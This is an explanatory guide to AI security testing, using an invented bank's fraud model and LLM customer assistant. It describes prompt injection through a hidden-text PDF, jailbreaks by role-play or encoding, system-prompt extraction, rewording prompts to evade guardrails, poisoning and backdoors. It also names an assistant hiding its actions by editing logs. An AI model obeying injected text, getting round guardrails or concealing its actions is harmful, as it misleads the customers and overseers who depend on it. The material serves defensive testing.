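# Combining robustness testing, LLM red teaming and runtime guardrails in an AI security programme

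## What is being combined, and the example used throughout

In an AI security programme, an organisation looks for weaknesses in its AI systems and limits the damage from attacks. Robustness testing, the oldest part of the programme, measures how well a trained model performs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, by hand or with tools, to find weaknesses before others do. Runtime guardrails are controls outside the main model that check or restrict inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs.

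The methods differ because they apply to different kinds of AI system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, separates predictive from generative AI. A predictive model takes an input such as a payment, an image or an email and returns a label, score or forecast. Generative AI produces new content that resembles its training data. The generative systems relevant here are large language models (LLMs), which produce text, and the applications that companies build on them. An LLM application includes the model, the operator's instructions, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call and the filters on its inputs and outputs. An application that takes actions through tools over several steps is an agent.

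Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI. These systems are also easier to score than LLM applications. A fraud model's answer is right or wrong, whereas an LLM application returns free text or an action, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as a failure.

### The bank

The running example is an invented bank, and all of its figures are illustrative. The bank uses a fraud model to score each card payment and stops payments that score above a set threshold. It also has a customer assistant, an LLM application that answers questions in a chat window. The assistant retrieves documents, such as account terms and files sent in by customers and merchants. It can also issue refunds and send email, which makes it an agent. Guardrails check each customer request, each tool call before it runs, and each reply before it goes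 out.

The assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day. Of these, 1,000 are attacks, or one in a thousand.

### The main attacks

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. A thief with a stolen card might split one large purchase into several, or buy from a different type of shop, until the fraud score drops below the bank's threshold. Attackers don't need to know how the model works, because they can search for a successful change by submitting inputs and watching the answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries.

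Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The fraud model learns from past payments that the bank has labelled honest or fraudulent, so anyone who can add fraudulent payments labelled as honest to that history can teach the model to accept more of them. Some poisoned models have a backdoor, which means they behave normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

The other two attacks on predictive models steal information. In model extraction, an attacker collects a model's answers and uses them to build a copy that performs about as well. The copy is often a step towards another attack, since the attacker can rehearse evasion on it without the bank noticing. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it learned from, so the simplest version of the attack treats an unusually low error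 as a sign that the record was one of them. For a bank, that could disclose that a named person is a customer.

Poisoning and extraction also work against LLMs, but most attacks on the assistant would arrive as ordinary text. An LLM receives its instructions and its data through the same channel and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Vassilev and colleagues compare this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection exploits the weakness in LLMs, using text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text arrives through a document or a tool result. Suppose a merchant sends the bank a PDF containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund the full amount and email the account history to an outside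 address. The customer who later asks about that purchase is not the attacker, and the question contains nothing for an input filter to catch.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The user might ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or write the request in an encoding or a less common language that the model's safety training did not cover. One message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, but the harm differs. A customer who gets money-laundering advice from the assistant has jailbroken it, even though no refund was misdirected.

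Data leakage is the disclosure of information that the application holds and the user should not see, such as training data, another customer's documents, or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). Very crude methods can work. Vassilev and colleagues describe early experiments in which asking some models to repeat every sentence of the conversation was enough to recover their system prompts.

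The vocabulary for agents is still changing. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. The draft uses "SI", for super intelligence, where older editions use "AI", because of a September executive order. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes the order.

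### Where the work happens, and how to count its results

CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery) is the automated pipeline that builds, tests and releases software. The bank's developers use it whenever they change the assistant's instructions or replace a model, so it is the natural place for security tests that have to run after every such change. Guardrail alerts go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks on an organisation's systems and responds to them.

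OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, applies the term "red teaming" to both predictive and generative systems in its guide *AI security testing*. Many people who work on LLMs use the term only for attacks on language models. A bank that buys "AI red teaming" from a supplier should therefore ask whether the service covers its fraud model.

Guardrails make two kinds of mistake, missing attacks and flagging harmless requests. Three measures describe how often these mistakes happen. The table shows one day of the bank's traffic with a guardrail that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. Both rates are illustrative.

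| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the guardrail flags, here 900 out of 1,000 (90%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000 (1%). Precision is the share of flagged requests that are real attacks, here 900 out of 10,890 (about 8%). A SOC analyst who opened these alerts would find roughly eleven false alarms for each attack.

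Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the guardrail. If half of all requests were attacks, the same guardrail would have a precision of almost 99%. Test sets often contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does, so precision measured in a test is a poor guide to precision at the bank unless the mix is similar.

### Where the practices came from

Adversarial machine learning is the academic study of attacks on learning systems. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to an email could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters and leave the message readable. Vassilev and colleagues go back further, to a theoretical paper from 1988. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two groups independently found an efficient way to build misleading inputs for neural networks by calculating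 which small changes would move the output most. Researchers published more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. Toolkits gathered the published attacks into libraries that other people could run. IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, which the company later donated to the Linux Foundation, covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks.

People who tested language models had much less to work with at first. They depended on whatever code researchers chose to publish and on tips from Twitter and Discord, according to *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024). Scanners that appeared from about 2023 filled part of the gap. They send a model large numbers of prepared attack prompts and check the replies automatically, much as a network scanner sends packets and reads the responses. One scanner, garak, had 33 categories of probe by the time of *Uncovering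 Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). Filters around chat products developed over roughly the same years. Derczynski and colleagues cite work from 2020 to 2023 on detecting and blocking unwanted inputs and outputs, but they doubt that one guardrail could suit every product, since what counts as a failure in one setting may be harmless in another.

### Why they belong in one programme

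Many guardrails are classifiers that score a piece of text and block it if the score is above a threshold. The bank's fraud model treats payments the same way. Such a guardrail is a predictive model, so attackers can evade it like any other. They start with a prompt that the guardrail blocks, then swap words for synonyms, change the formatting or encode part of the text until a version gets through that the LLM still follows. Spammers evaded text filters in a similar way, by misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with innocent ones. Testers also use these variations, an exercise OWASP describes as "in essence an Evasion attack test on the detection mechanisms".

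So the people who test the fraud model already know much of what they need to test the assistant's input guardrail. Attackers have more freedom with prompts, though, because an altered photograph usually has to look unchanged to a person, while an altered prompt can look like gibberish as long as the LLM acts on it. OWASP also cautions that a guardrail that withstands simple variations will put off people who are playing around, but tools for generating variations are easy to get. For severe harms, it expects systems to resist attackers who make a deliberate effort.

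The other practices can use what red teaming finds. If a tester gets the assistant to pay a refund into the wrong account, the bank can store the attack with an automatic check for whether it succeeded, and rerun both after every change. In one OWASP example, the attack is a support ticket with hidden text requesting a database password, and the check looks for a password lookup followed by any action that sends data outside. OWASP advises running each test several times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and repeating the whole set at least before each deployment. Testers can also use stored attacks to generate new ones. Derczynski and colleagues fine-tuned an attacking model on conversations that had made earlier targets fail, so that it could improvise against the next target.

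The same finding often becomes a guardrail rule. The bank could block any refund to an account other than the one that paid, and no rewording of the prompt would get around that. A rule that looks for the tester's exact phrase is much weaker. Derczynski and colleagues note that the keyword checks in their own scanner have this weakness, since they catch a single known problem and do not generalise to unseen ones. Either rule can also block honest customers (someone whose card has expired may need the refund sent elsewhere), so the bank has to add harmless requests to the test set along with the attacks.

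Live traffic is the remaining source of tests, and it contains inputs that nobody in the bank would have thought of. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside images, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with software that extracted the words, and spammers then added visual noise to defeat it. Biggio and Roli use this history to argue that designers should simulate attacks before deployment instead of waiting for them. The advice is sound, but designers can only simulate attacks that somebody has imagined. In June, NIST (2026) presented a proof, in the tradition of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that in the agency's view supports a shift to continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

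Teams can also use logs to correct their assumptions about how attackers behave. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the optimisation methods common in the academic literature. A team that tested only with sophisticated attacks could have missed the ones that were reaching the analysts.

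The bank can mine its guardrail logs in the same way. Confirmed attacks go into the red team's collection, and false alarms go into the set of harmless requests that a guardrail must let through. But the flagged requests don't include the attacks that the guardrail missed. In the table above, 100 of the 989,110 unflagged requests each day are attacks, so analysts sampling them at random would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. The bank still depends mostly on its red team to find the kinds of attack that its guardrails miss.

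## Deciding what to test and against which attacker

The bank starts planning with an inventory of every model, prompt, data source, tool and guardrail, and marks each place where an outsider can influence an input. Some of these places are easy to overlook. For instance, a merchant chooses the name that appears on a payment record, and the assistant reads that name whenever it looks up a purchase. Outsiders can also influence the fraud model's training, because some of its fraud labels come from customers who dispute payments, and some of those customers lie.

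The prompts on the list should include everything the application adds to a customer's question, such as tool descriptions and internal policy text. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume users could discover this hidden material and to keep passwords out of it. The list should also include models and guardrails from outside suppliers.

### Describing the attacker

A model that resists one attacker can fail against another, so each test needs a description of the attacker's access, effort and goal.

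An attacker who has the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change in each input affects the output. At the bank, this attacker could be an employee, an intruder on the servers, or anyone if the model is a public download. Most attackers see only the model's outputs, and a card thief sees only whether the payment goes through.

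Some attackers get round this through model extraction, which gives them a substitute model to practise attacks on. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team extracted an internal model that allocated cloud resources, then made the original approve requests it should have refused.

Effort includes money and skill as well as the number of tries. The evasion methods that need fewer than 1,000 tries can still be expensive. If the bank blocks a card after five declined payments (an illustrative figure), a thief could use up 200 stolen cards on 1,000 tries. Someone attacking the assistant can keep sending prompts for free.

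The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. A thief who gets a $3 payment past a fraud model has fooled the model but gained almost nothing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published "real-world" attacks and found that some would not have given a real attacker what they wanted, and that academics had carried out others without any malicious purpose.

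### What the public catalogues add

Three bodies publish catalogues that help a team fill in these descriptions. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by type of AI system, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A planner can work through those headings for each item on the inventory. The goals include making a system unavailable, so the bank might consider users who send requests designed to run up the assistant's computing bill. The taxonomy doesn't cover how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. It also excludes failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy.

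ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, covers the stages of an attack from early research on the target to the damage. By May 2026 it held about 101 techniques under 16 tactics, plus 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders. Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so a security team will already know them. ATLAS adds two tactics for AI, which cover gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it.

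MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity rating for each technique in ATLAS. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has been shown to work on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by real attackers. A team short of time can start with the realized techniques. The catalogue now changes every month (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*), so a test plan should record which release it used.

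The Microsoft case study in ATLAS was an exercise, although CyberDefenders calls the ATLAS case studies real attacks on real systems. The bank also cannot use a general catalogue to estimate what an attack would cost it. For the fraud model, the bank can add MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, which Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) describe as a joint product of fraud analysts and cyber defenders. The framework covers how thieves turn access into money, since the last of its seven tactics is monetization, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*.

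OWASP has separate top-ten lists for classical machine learning, LLM applications and agents. The current LLM list, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, ranks prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving an application more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The bank also needs the agent list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list covers models that use tools and carry memory between sessions.

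The LLM list partly fills the gap in the NIST taxonomy by including misinformation, which can do harm without an attacker. An appendix maps all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. But the ranking reflects the experience of many organisations, and a team still has to turn each risk into tests of its own system.

### What attackers and firms actually do

In 2020, few firms were doing this work. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, two of them banks. Of the 25 with a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst explained that "our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box". Asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations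 chose poisoning, six model theft and two adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion. The sample was small and left out startups, and the interviews recorded which attacks people feared, not which they had experienced.

Later evidence about firms is more limited than one would expect. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an interview study of 72 people by Boenisch and colleagues, which also found low awareness, because firms put functionality ahead of security. The 2026 paper still leaves open whether company security policies properly cover these attacks.

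OWASP's latest LLM list draws on a much larger body of evidence. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. OWASP gave this incident data a quarter of the weight in the ranking and a vote by practitioners the other three-quarters. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams defend heavily against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

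That may well be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely bothered with injection. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, with many incidents and few votes. The bank's assistant reads strangers' files and can pay out money, which gives the bank its own reason to put injection near the top.

On 4 August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of logged prompts that attackers had sent to commercial AI models. The attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos found no sophisticated techniques for deceiving the models. Plain, unverified claims usually worked, and the models' guardrails gave little protection. Even so, beginners produced working tools that did little, while experts built highly effective ones.

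These logs come from people who left them exposed, so they probably under-represent the most careful attackers. They also show people misusing general-purpose models, which differs from attacking a bank's assistant. Still, the finding fits the phishing study, whose attackers also relied on simple methods. A test plan should include an attacker who has little skill but a lot of patience, and who uses an AI model for help.

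### When gradient-based tests are not worth the cost

The same question arose earlier for predictive models. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", Apruzzese and colleagues drew on work with industry and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Such attackers may still exist, since a successful evasion may leave little trace, but the finding counts against spending most of a testing budget on gradient-based attacks.

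Suppose the bank also has a machine-learning detector that watches its network traffic for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why gradient attacks on such detectors are impractical. Outsiders have neither the model's parameters nor a way to query it. They also can't change each feature of the traffic freely, because the features depend on one another. The paper identifies simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attack. The bank should test those and spend the rest of the time on an ordinary penetration test, in which testers try to break into the network.

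The argument is weaker where an attacker can query a model or copy it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients to attack a malware detector, while accepting that a real attacker might not use them. Such an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one each time, which is much the same strategy but slower. Testers who have the model's parameters can therefore use gradients to find weaknesses that someone else might find by trial and error. That could be worthwhile for the fraud model, provided the testers allow only changes that a thief could make to a payment.

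### Ranking the attacks and assigning the tests

The bank ranks attacks by how much one success would cost and how often the attacker could repeat it. In an illustrative month, thieves get 50 payments of $400 past the fraud model, and the bank loses $20,000. The merchant's PDF with the hidden refund instruction could cost the bank more. If 2,000 customers ask about that merchant before anyone notices, and each conversation triggers a $150 refund, the bank loses $300,000. If the instruction worked in only one conversation in ten, the loss would still be $30,000.

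For agents, OWASP also considers how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effects last into later sessions or spread to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse them. It warns against dismissing a severe outcome just because it rarely appeared in testing.

Several high-ranking attacks often share a step, and that step deserves extra tests. MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attack patterns against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and find the techniques that attackers depend on. At the bank, every attempt to steal money through the assistant has to use the refund tool.

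The table gives the bank's first plan. The last column matters because many failures in AI products are ordinary software faults. If the document search returns another customer's file, the access controls have failed, even if the assistant then withholds the file.

| Component | Plausible attack | Practice that covers it | Ordinary security test also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model | A thief varies amounts and shops until a payment passes | Robustness testing | Check that cards lock after repeated declines |
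| Fraud training data | Someone gets fraudulent payments labelled as honest | Robustness testing, for poisoning | Review who can change labels |
| Assistant's model and prompts | A customer jailbreaks the assistant or extracts its instructions | Red teaming; guardrail on replies | Search prompts for passwords and keys |
| Document retrieval | A merchant's PDF carries hidden instructions | Red teaming through the real upload route; guardrail on tool calls | Search the index with another customer's login; feed malformed files to the PDF reader |
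| Refund and email tools | Injected text triggers a payment or sends data out | Red teaming; guardrail on tool calls | Send forged requests straight to the tools, without the LLM |
| Input guardrail | An attacker rewords a blocked prompt until it passes | Robustness testing and red teaming | Try to reach the LLM by a route that skips the guardrail |
| Activity logs | A hijacked assistant hides what it did | Red teaming | Check that the assistant's account cannot edit or delete logs |
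| Network intrusion detector | An intruder disguises traffic | Robustness testing with simple blind changes only | Penetration test of the network |

### Setting minimum coverage

If a team reports only that it red-teamed the assistant and found two problems, readers can't tell whether the testing took an afternoon or a month. OWASP therefore advises teams to define minimum coverage before they start: which layers they will test, how deeply, and with how many attack inputs. The four layers it names for agents are the model's reasoning, the tools, the infrastructure (including keys and logs) and the messages between agents. The bank has only one agent, so it can mark the last layer as not applicable.

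The number of turns in an attack can change the test result a great deal. Cisco tested 15 proprietary models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and the longer attacks between 7.9% and 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The two tests ranked the models differently, so a bank that chose its model on single-prompt results could pick one that resists longer attacks poorly.

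For example, the coverage statement for the assistant might require the red team to run 400 attack prompts five times each and pursue 60 attack goals for up to 15 turns each. It would also list the merchant upload route and the refund tool as in scope. The bank has to choose its own numbers, and it should set them higher for the attacks it ranks highest.

Before the attacks begin, testers should also confirm that each control works in normal use. Otherwise, if an attack obtains a refund above the limit, they can't tell whether the attacker defeated the limit or nobody had switched it on.

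The team reports anything it leaves untested as a finding. For example, if it runs out of time to test customer uploads, it lists that route as untested alongside the weaknesses it found and names someone to deal with it. Otherwise, a manager could reasonably assume that the route had passed.

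## Testing predictive models for robustness

An ordinary accuracy test scores a model on unmodified inputs. In a robustness test, testers change each input within a limit called the perturbation budget, looking for a version that the model gets wrong. The result depends heavily on which changes they allow and how well they search.

### Evasion as a search for the worst input

Loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's answer is. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the loss small. An attacker who wants to evade the finished model leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

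maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in S

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. S is the perturbation budget, the set of changes the test allows. Researchers often scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and then define S by a limit on distance. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single feature, an L2 limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and an L0 limit caps the number of features that change.

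With the model's parameters, a tester can follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. The tester works out whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the loss, then moves every feature that way by the full allowance, ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

An illustrative fraud model multiplies three features by 3, 2 and −1 and adds the results. A fraudulent payment has a total of 0.4, which the model converts to a 60% probability of fraud, and the bank stops anything above 50%. With ε set at 0.1, the tester lowers the first two features by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The total falls by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, to −0.2. The probability drops to 45% and the payment goes through. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so changing each one by a much smaller amount can have the same effect.

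One step is enough here because the model only adds up weighted features. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, and a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent uses many short steps:

1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient and move each feature a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the new input lies outside the budget, move it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
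4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model gives the wrong answer or the steps run out, then try again from other starting points.

Many fraud models consist of decision trees, whose scores jump at certain input values and stay flat in between. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the tester has to search using the model's outputs alone. OWASP gives the example of Square Attack, which works on images. The tester picks a random square, shifts its pixels as far as the budget allows and gets a new score from the model. The tester keeps the change if the score for the correct label falls and discards it otherwise. The squares shrink as the search goes on, so later changes are finer.

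A tester can adapt Square Attack to payments by changing random groups of features instead of square patches of an image. The main difficulty is that the attack requires the model's score, which a card thief never sees. Vassilev and colleagues describe several attacks that require only the model's final decision, including HopSkipJump. In HopSkipJump, the tester starts with a payment the model approves and changes it to resemble the fraudulent one the thief wants to make, keeping it just inside the approval boundary. Testing small variations near that boundary shows how to change the payment next.

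Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly both in their original form and under every attack within the budget. Testers can miss an attack that would succeed, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure but can't be higher.

### The OWASP evasion test in order

OWASP's procedure covers the whole system as well as the model. The tester looks for inputs that mislead the model, then checks whether rate limits or detection would stop an attacker from searching for them, and whether the attacker could prepare them on a substitute model.

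The tester first writes down what makes an attacker's input feasible. The input must get past any anomaly detection or human check, which limits how far it can differ from normal inputs. The attacker must also be able to produce it. For example, if a system takes pictures directly from a low-resolution camera, an outside attacker cannot precisely change individual pixels.

The tester then runs gradient attacks on inputs that the model classifies correctly, using full knowledge of the model if an attacker could realistically get its parameters. Some attacks spread small changes across the whole input, while others make a large change in one place, like the black and white stickers that researchers put on road signs to fool a sign classifier. OWASP also calls for testing inputs that belong to none of the model's classes.

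If the full-knowledge search finds nothing harmful, or the tester has reason to skip it, the next search uses only the model's outputs. The third search uses a substitute model. OWASP illustrates it with a system that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips the full-knowledge search because an outsider is very unlikely to steal the private model. The outputs-only search finds some misleading photographs, but most are infeasible and the rest do no harm. Nobody has published a model for the same task, but there is a database of horse photographs with ages, and the likely attackers include a machine-learning expert with several days to spare. So the tester trains a substitute on the database, runs projected gradient descent against it, and tries the resulting photographs on the real system. Several mislead it, and the system fails the test because one of them would cause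 unacceptable harm.

Attacks carry over from a substitute model to the target because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. Vassilev and colleagues report that success also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. If attacks built on the first substitute fail, the tester should probably try a different kind of substitute before ruling out this method.

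The last search relies on knowledge of the subject. OWASP, for example, suggests checking whether a vision model mistakes a red balloon on a sidewalk for a stop sign. Criminals have used equally simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-verification company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some by people wearing masks or showing videos of someone else. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a man who, according to US prosecutors, used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

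At every stage, the tester stops once the search has taken more effort than the attacker would put in. If it is unclear whether an input is feasible, the tester can check separately, for example by testing whether an existing control would block it. The system fails if any feasible input would cause unacceptable harm, in which case the developers add protections and the tester starts again.

Testers can judge a system on one harmful input if a single mistake could injure someone. A fraud model always misses some fraudulent payments, so the bank needs to know how many more it would miss under attack. OWASP allows for this, noting that in some uses only a series of evasions causes unacceptable harm. The bank therefore keeps searching after the first successful evasion and counts how many it finds.

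### The fraud model under attack

The bank's testers take 1,000 past frauds, of which the model catches 900 without any attack. The testers then attack those 900 under three different budgets. All figures here are illustrative.

| Changes the test allows | Evasions among the 900 | Frauds still caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 900 (90%) |
| Any change to any feature | 850 | 50 (5%) |
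| Only changes a thief can make | 270 | 630 (63%) |
| The same changes, with at most 50 tries | 90 | 810 (81%) |

In the unrestricted test, the search can add ten years to the age of the account or rewrite the cardholder's spending history. It can also produce impossible payments, such as one larger than the daily total that includes it. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of security data in which attacks designed for images caused the same problem.

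A thief can choose the amount, the type of shop and the time. The testers therefore change only these details in the payment itself and let the bank's software recalculate everything that depends on them. They also set a minimum amount, so that trivial payments don't count. If this leaves 20 amounts, ten types of shop and six times of day, each fraud has 1,200 possible versions. The testers can score all 1,080,000 versions of the 900 frauds, so the 63% is exact for that list of changes and a better search could not lower it.

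The limit of 50 tries comes from the card lock, which blocks a card after five declines, so 50 tries would use up ten stolen cards. The lock reduces evasions from 270 to 90. At $400 a payment, the 180 frauds it prevents are worth $72,000, which gives a manager a rough idea of what it would cost to allow more declines before blocking a card.

If the bank acted on the 5% figure, it might replace a model that works reasonably well, or spend money protecting features that no thief can change. Developers can still use the unrestricted result to see which features the model relies on most, but it doesn't estimate losses, because no attacker has that much freedom.

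The 81% figure also has a weakness, because it assumes that thieves work alone. A gang that pools what it learns from 200 stolen cards has 1,000 tries, and a gang with a good substitute model may need very few tries on the real system. The bank should report the 63% next to the 81%, as an estimate of what is left if the limit on tries stops working.

None of these figures covers honest payments. A model that stopped every payment would have perfect robust accuracy on fraud, so the testers also report the share of honest payments that the model stops.

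### Shorter tests for poisoning, extraction and membership inference

To test for poisoning, the bank trains a second copy of the fraud model on data that the testers have tampered with. They might relabel some fraudulent gift-card purchases as legitimate, as a lying customer could. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 test frauds involve gift cards, and that the tampered copy catches seven of them where the clean model caught 18. The total caught falls only from 900 to 889, which a routine accuracy check could easily miss. The testers therefore report the detection rate for the targeted group as well as for all frauds, and how many labels they changed.

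For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the share of frauds carrying the attacker's pattern that the model fails to catch. Software exists for finding backdoors in finished models, but Vassilev and colleagues note that most of it was designed for image classifiers and assumes a fixed pattern. Regular retraining adds to the risk. Attackers once sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter, relying on Google to keep updating it with new mail.

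In an extraction test, the testers submit payments, train a copy on the model's outputs, and measure how often the copy and the original agree on payments that were not used to train either. The result means little without the number of queries used. Overall agreement can also be high when the copy is useless. If the fraud model stops 1% of payments, a copy that approves everything agrees with it 99% of the time. More informative measures are agreement on frauds and on payments near the threshold, and the share of evasions developed on the copy that also work against the original. Rate limits and alerts for unusual queries make extraction harder, although Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers can get round them.

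For membership inference, the testers need some records that were in the training data (members) and some that were not. They run the attack on both and report how many members it identifies at a low false positive rate, such as one non-member in 1,000 wrongly identified as a member. An average over all records can hide the problem, because an attack that does barely better than guessing overall may still identify a few customers with near certainty. The simple attack looks for an unusually low loss. Another attack trains thousands of imitation models to learn how members and non-members differ, which takes much more computation. Vassilev and colleagues report that the two perform similarly at low false positive rates, so the bank can start with the simple one.

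The main protection is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. A parameter called ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and usually a less accurate model. Organisations often choose large values. The 2020 US census release used 19.61, and at that level the mathematical guarantee alone gives little indication of how much an attacker could learn. Vassilev and colleagues recommend attacking the trained model too, for example by planting artificial records and checking whether they can be detected. Differential privacy protects only the training records, so the bank would still need its extraction test.

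### How evaluations mislead

High robust accuracy can mean that a model is hard to evade, or that the testers used weak attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another that defeated 13 published defences. All of these had performed well in their developers' own tests. The second study argued for adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence they face. A supplier who reports results from the one-step gradient method alone has provided very little evidence of robustness.

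Some defences only hide the gradient. Suppose the bank rounds every amount to the nearest $50 before scoring it. Changing $410 to $411 then has no effect on the score, so the gradient for the amount is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction in which to change it. Measured robust accuracy jumps, but a thief who tries $370 instead of $410 is no worse off than before. A tester who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Testers who are unaware of it can still suspect a hidden gradient if an attack that uses only the model's outputs succeeds more often than one with full knowledge of the model, or if the attack still fails after the budget is removed.

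A badly chosen budget can make a test miss realistic attacks or include impossible ones. Suppose the testers let each scaled feature change by at most 0.1. If the model records each type of shop as 0 or 1, this cap rules out a switch from an electronics shop to a supermarket, which a thief can easily make. The cap still allows small changes to the account's age, which the thief can't change.

Text has a similar problem, because swapping a word for a supposed synonym can change a sentence's meaning. The team behind TextAttack, a toolkit for attacking text models, examined two leading synonym attacks and found that the altered sentences often lost their original meaning and that 38% had new grammatical errors. Under stricter rules for preserving meaning and grammar, the attack success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the apparent weakness had come from sentences that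 should not have counted. The team also advises against comparing published attacks directly, because a higher success rate may come from looser rules.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, makes the broader criticism in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* that evaluations often rely on simplistic measures that may have little to do with security. Its programme instead tested defences in realistic scenarios, much as the bank limits changes to those a thief can make.

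### Making the model harder to evade

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training process. At each step, the developers attack the current model, then train it on the altered inputs with their correct labels:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average of [max L(f(x + δ), y) over δ in S]

The inner part is the same search an attacker runs. Stronger attacks during training make the model more resistant but slow training down. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. For a model made of decision trees, the bank can add the evasions it found to the training data, retrain, and then run a fresh attack, because stopping the old evasions proves little about new ones.

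The larger drawback of hardening is usually lower accuracy when nobody attacks. Suppose the hardened fraud model catches 860 of 1,000 frauds without an attack, down from 900 before hardening. The realistic attack with 50 tries gets 40 of those otherwise caught frauds past the hardened model, compared with 90 for the old one. If every thief uses the attack, the hardened model catches 820 frauds and the old one 810. If only one thief in ten uses it, the hardened model catches 856 on average and the old one 891. The hardened model catches more fraud only if more than 80% of thieves use the attack.

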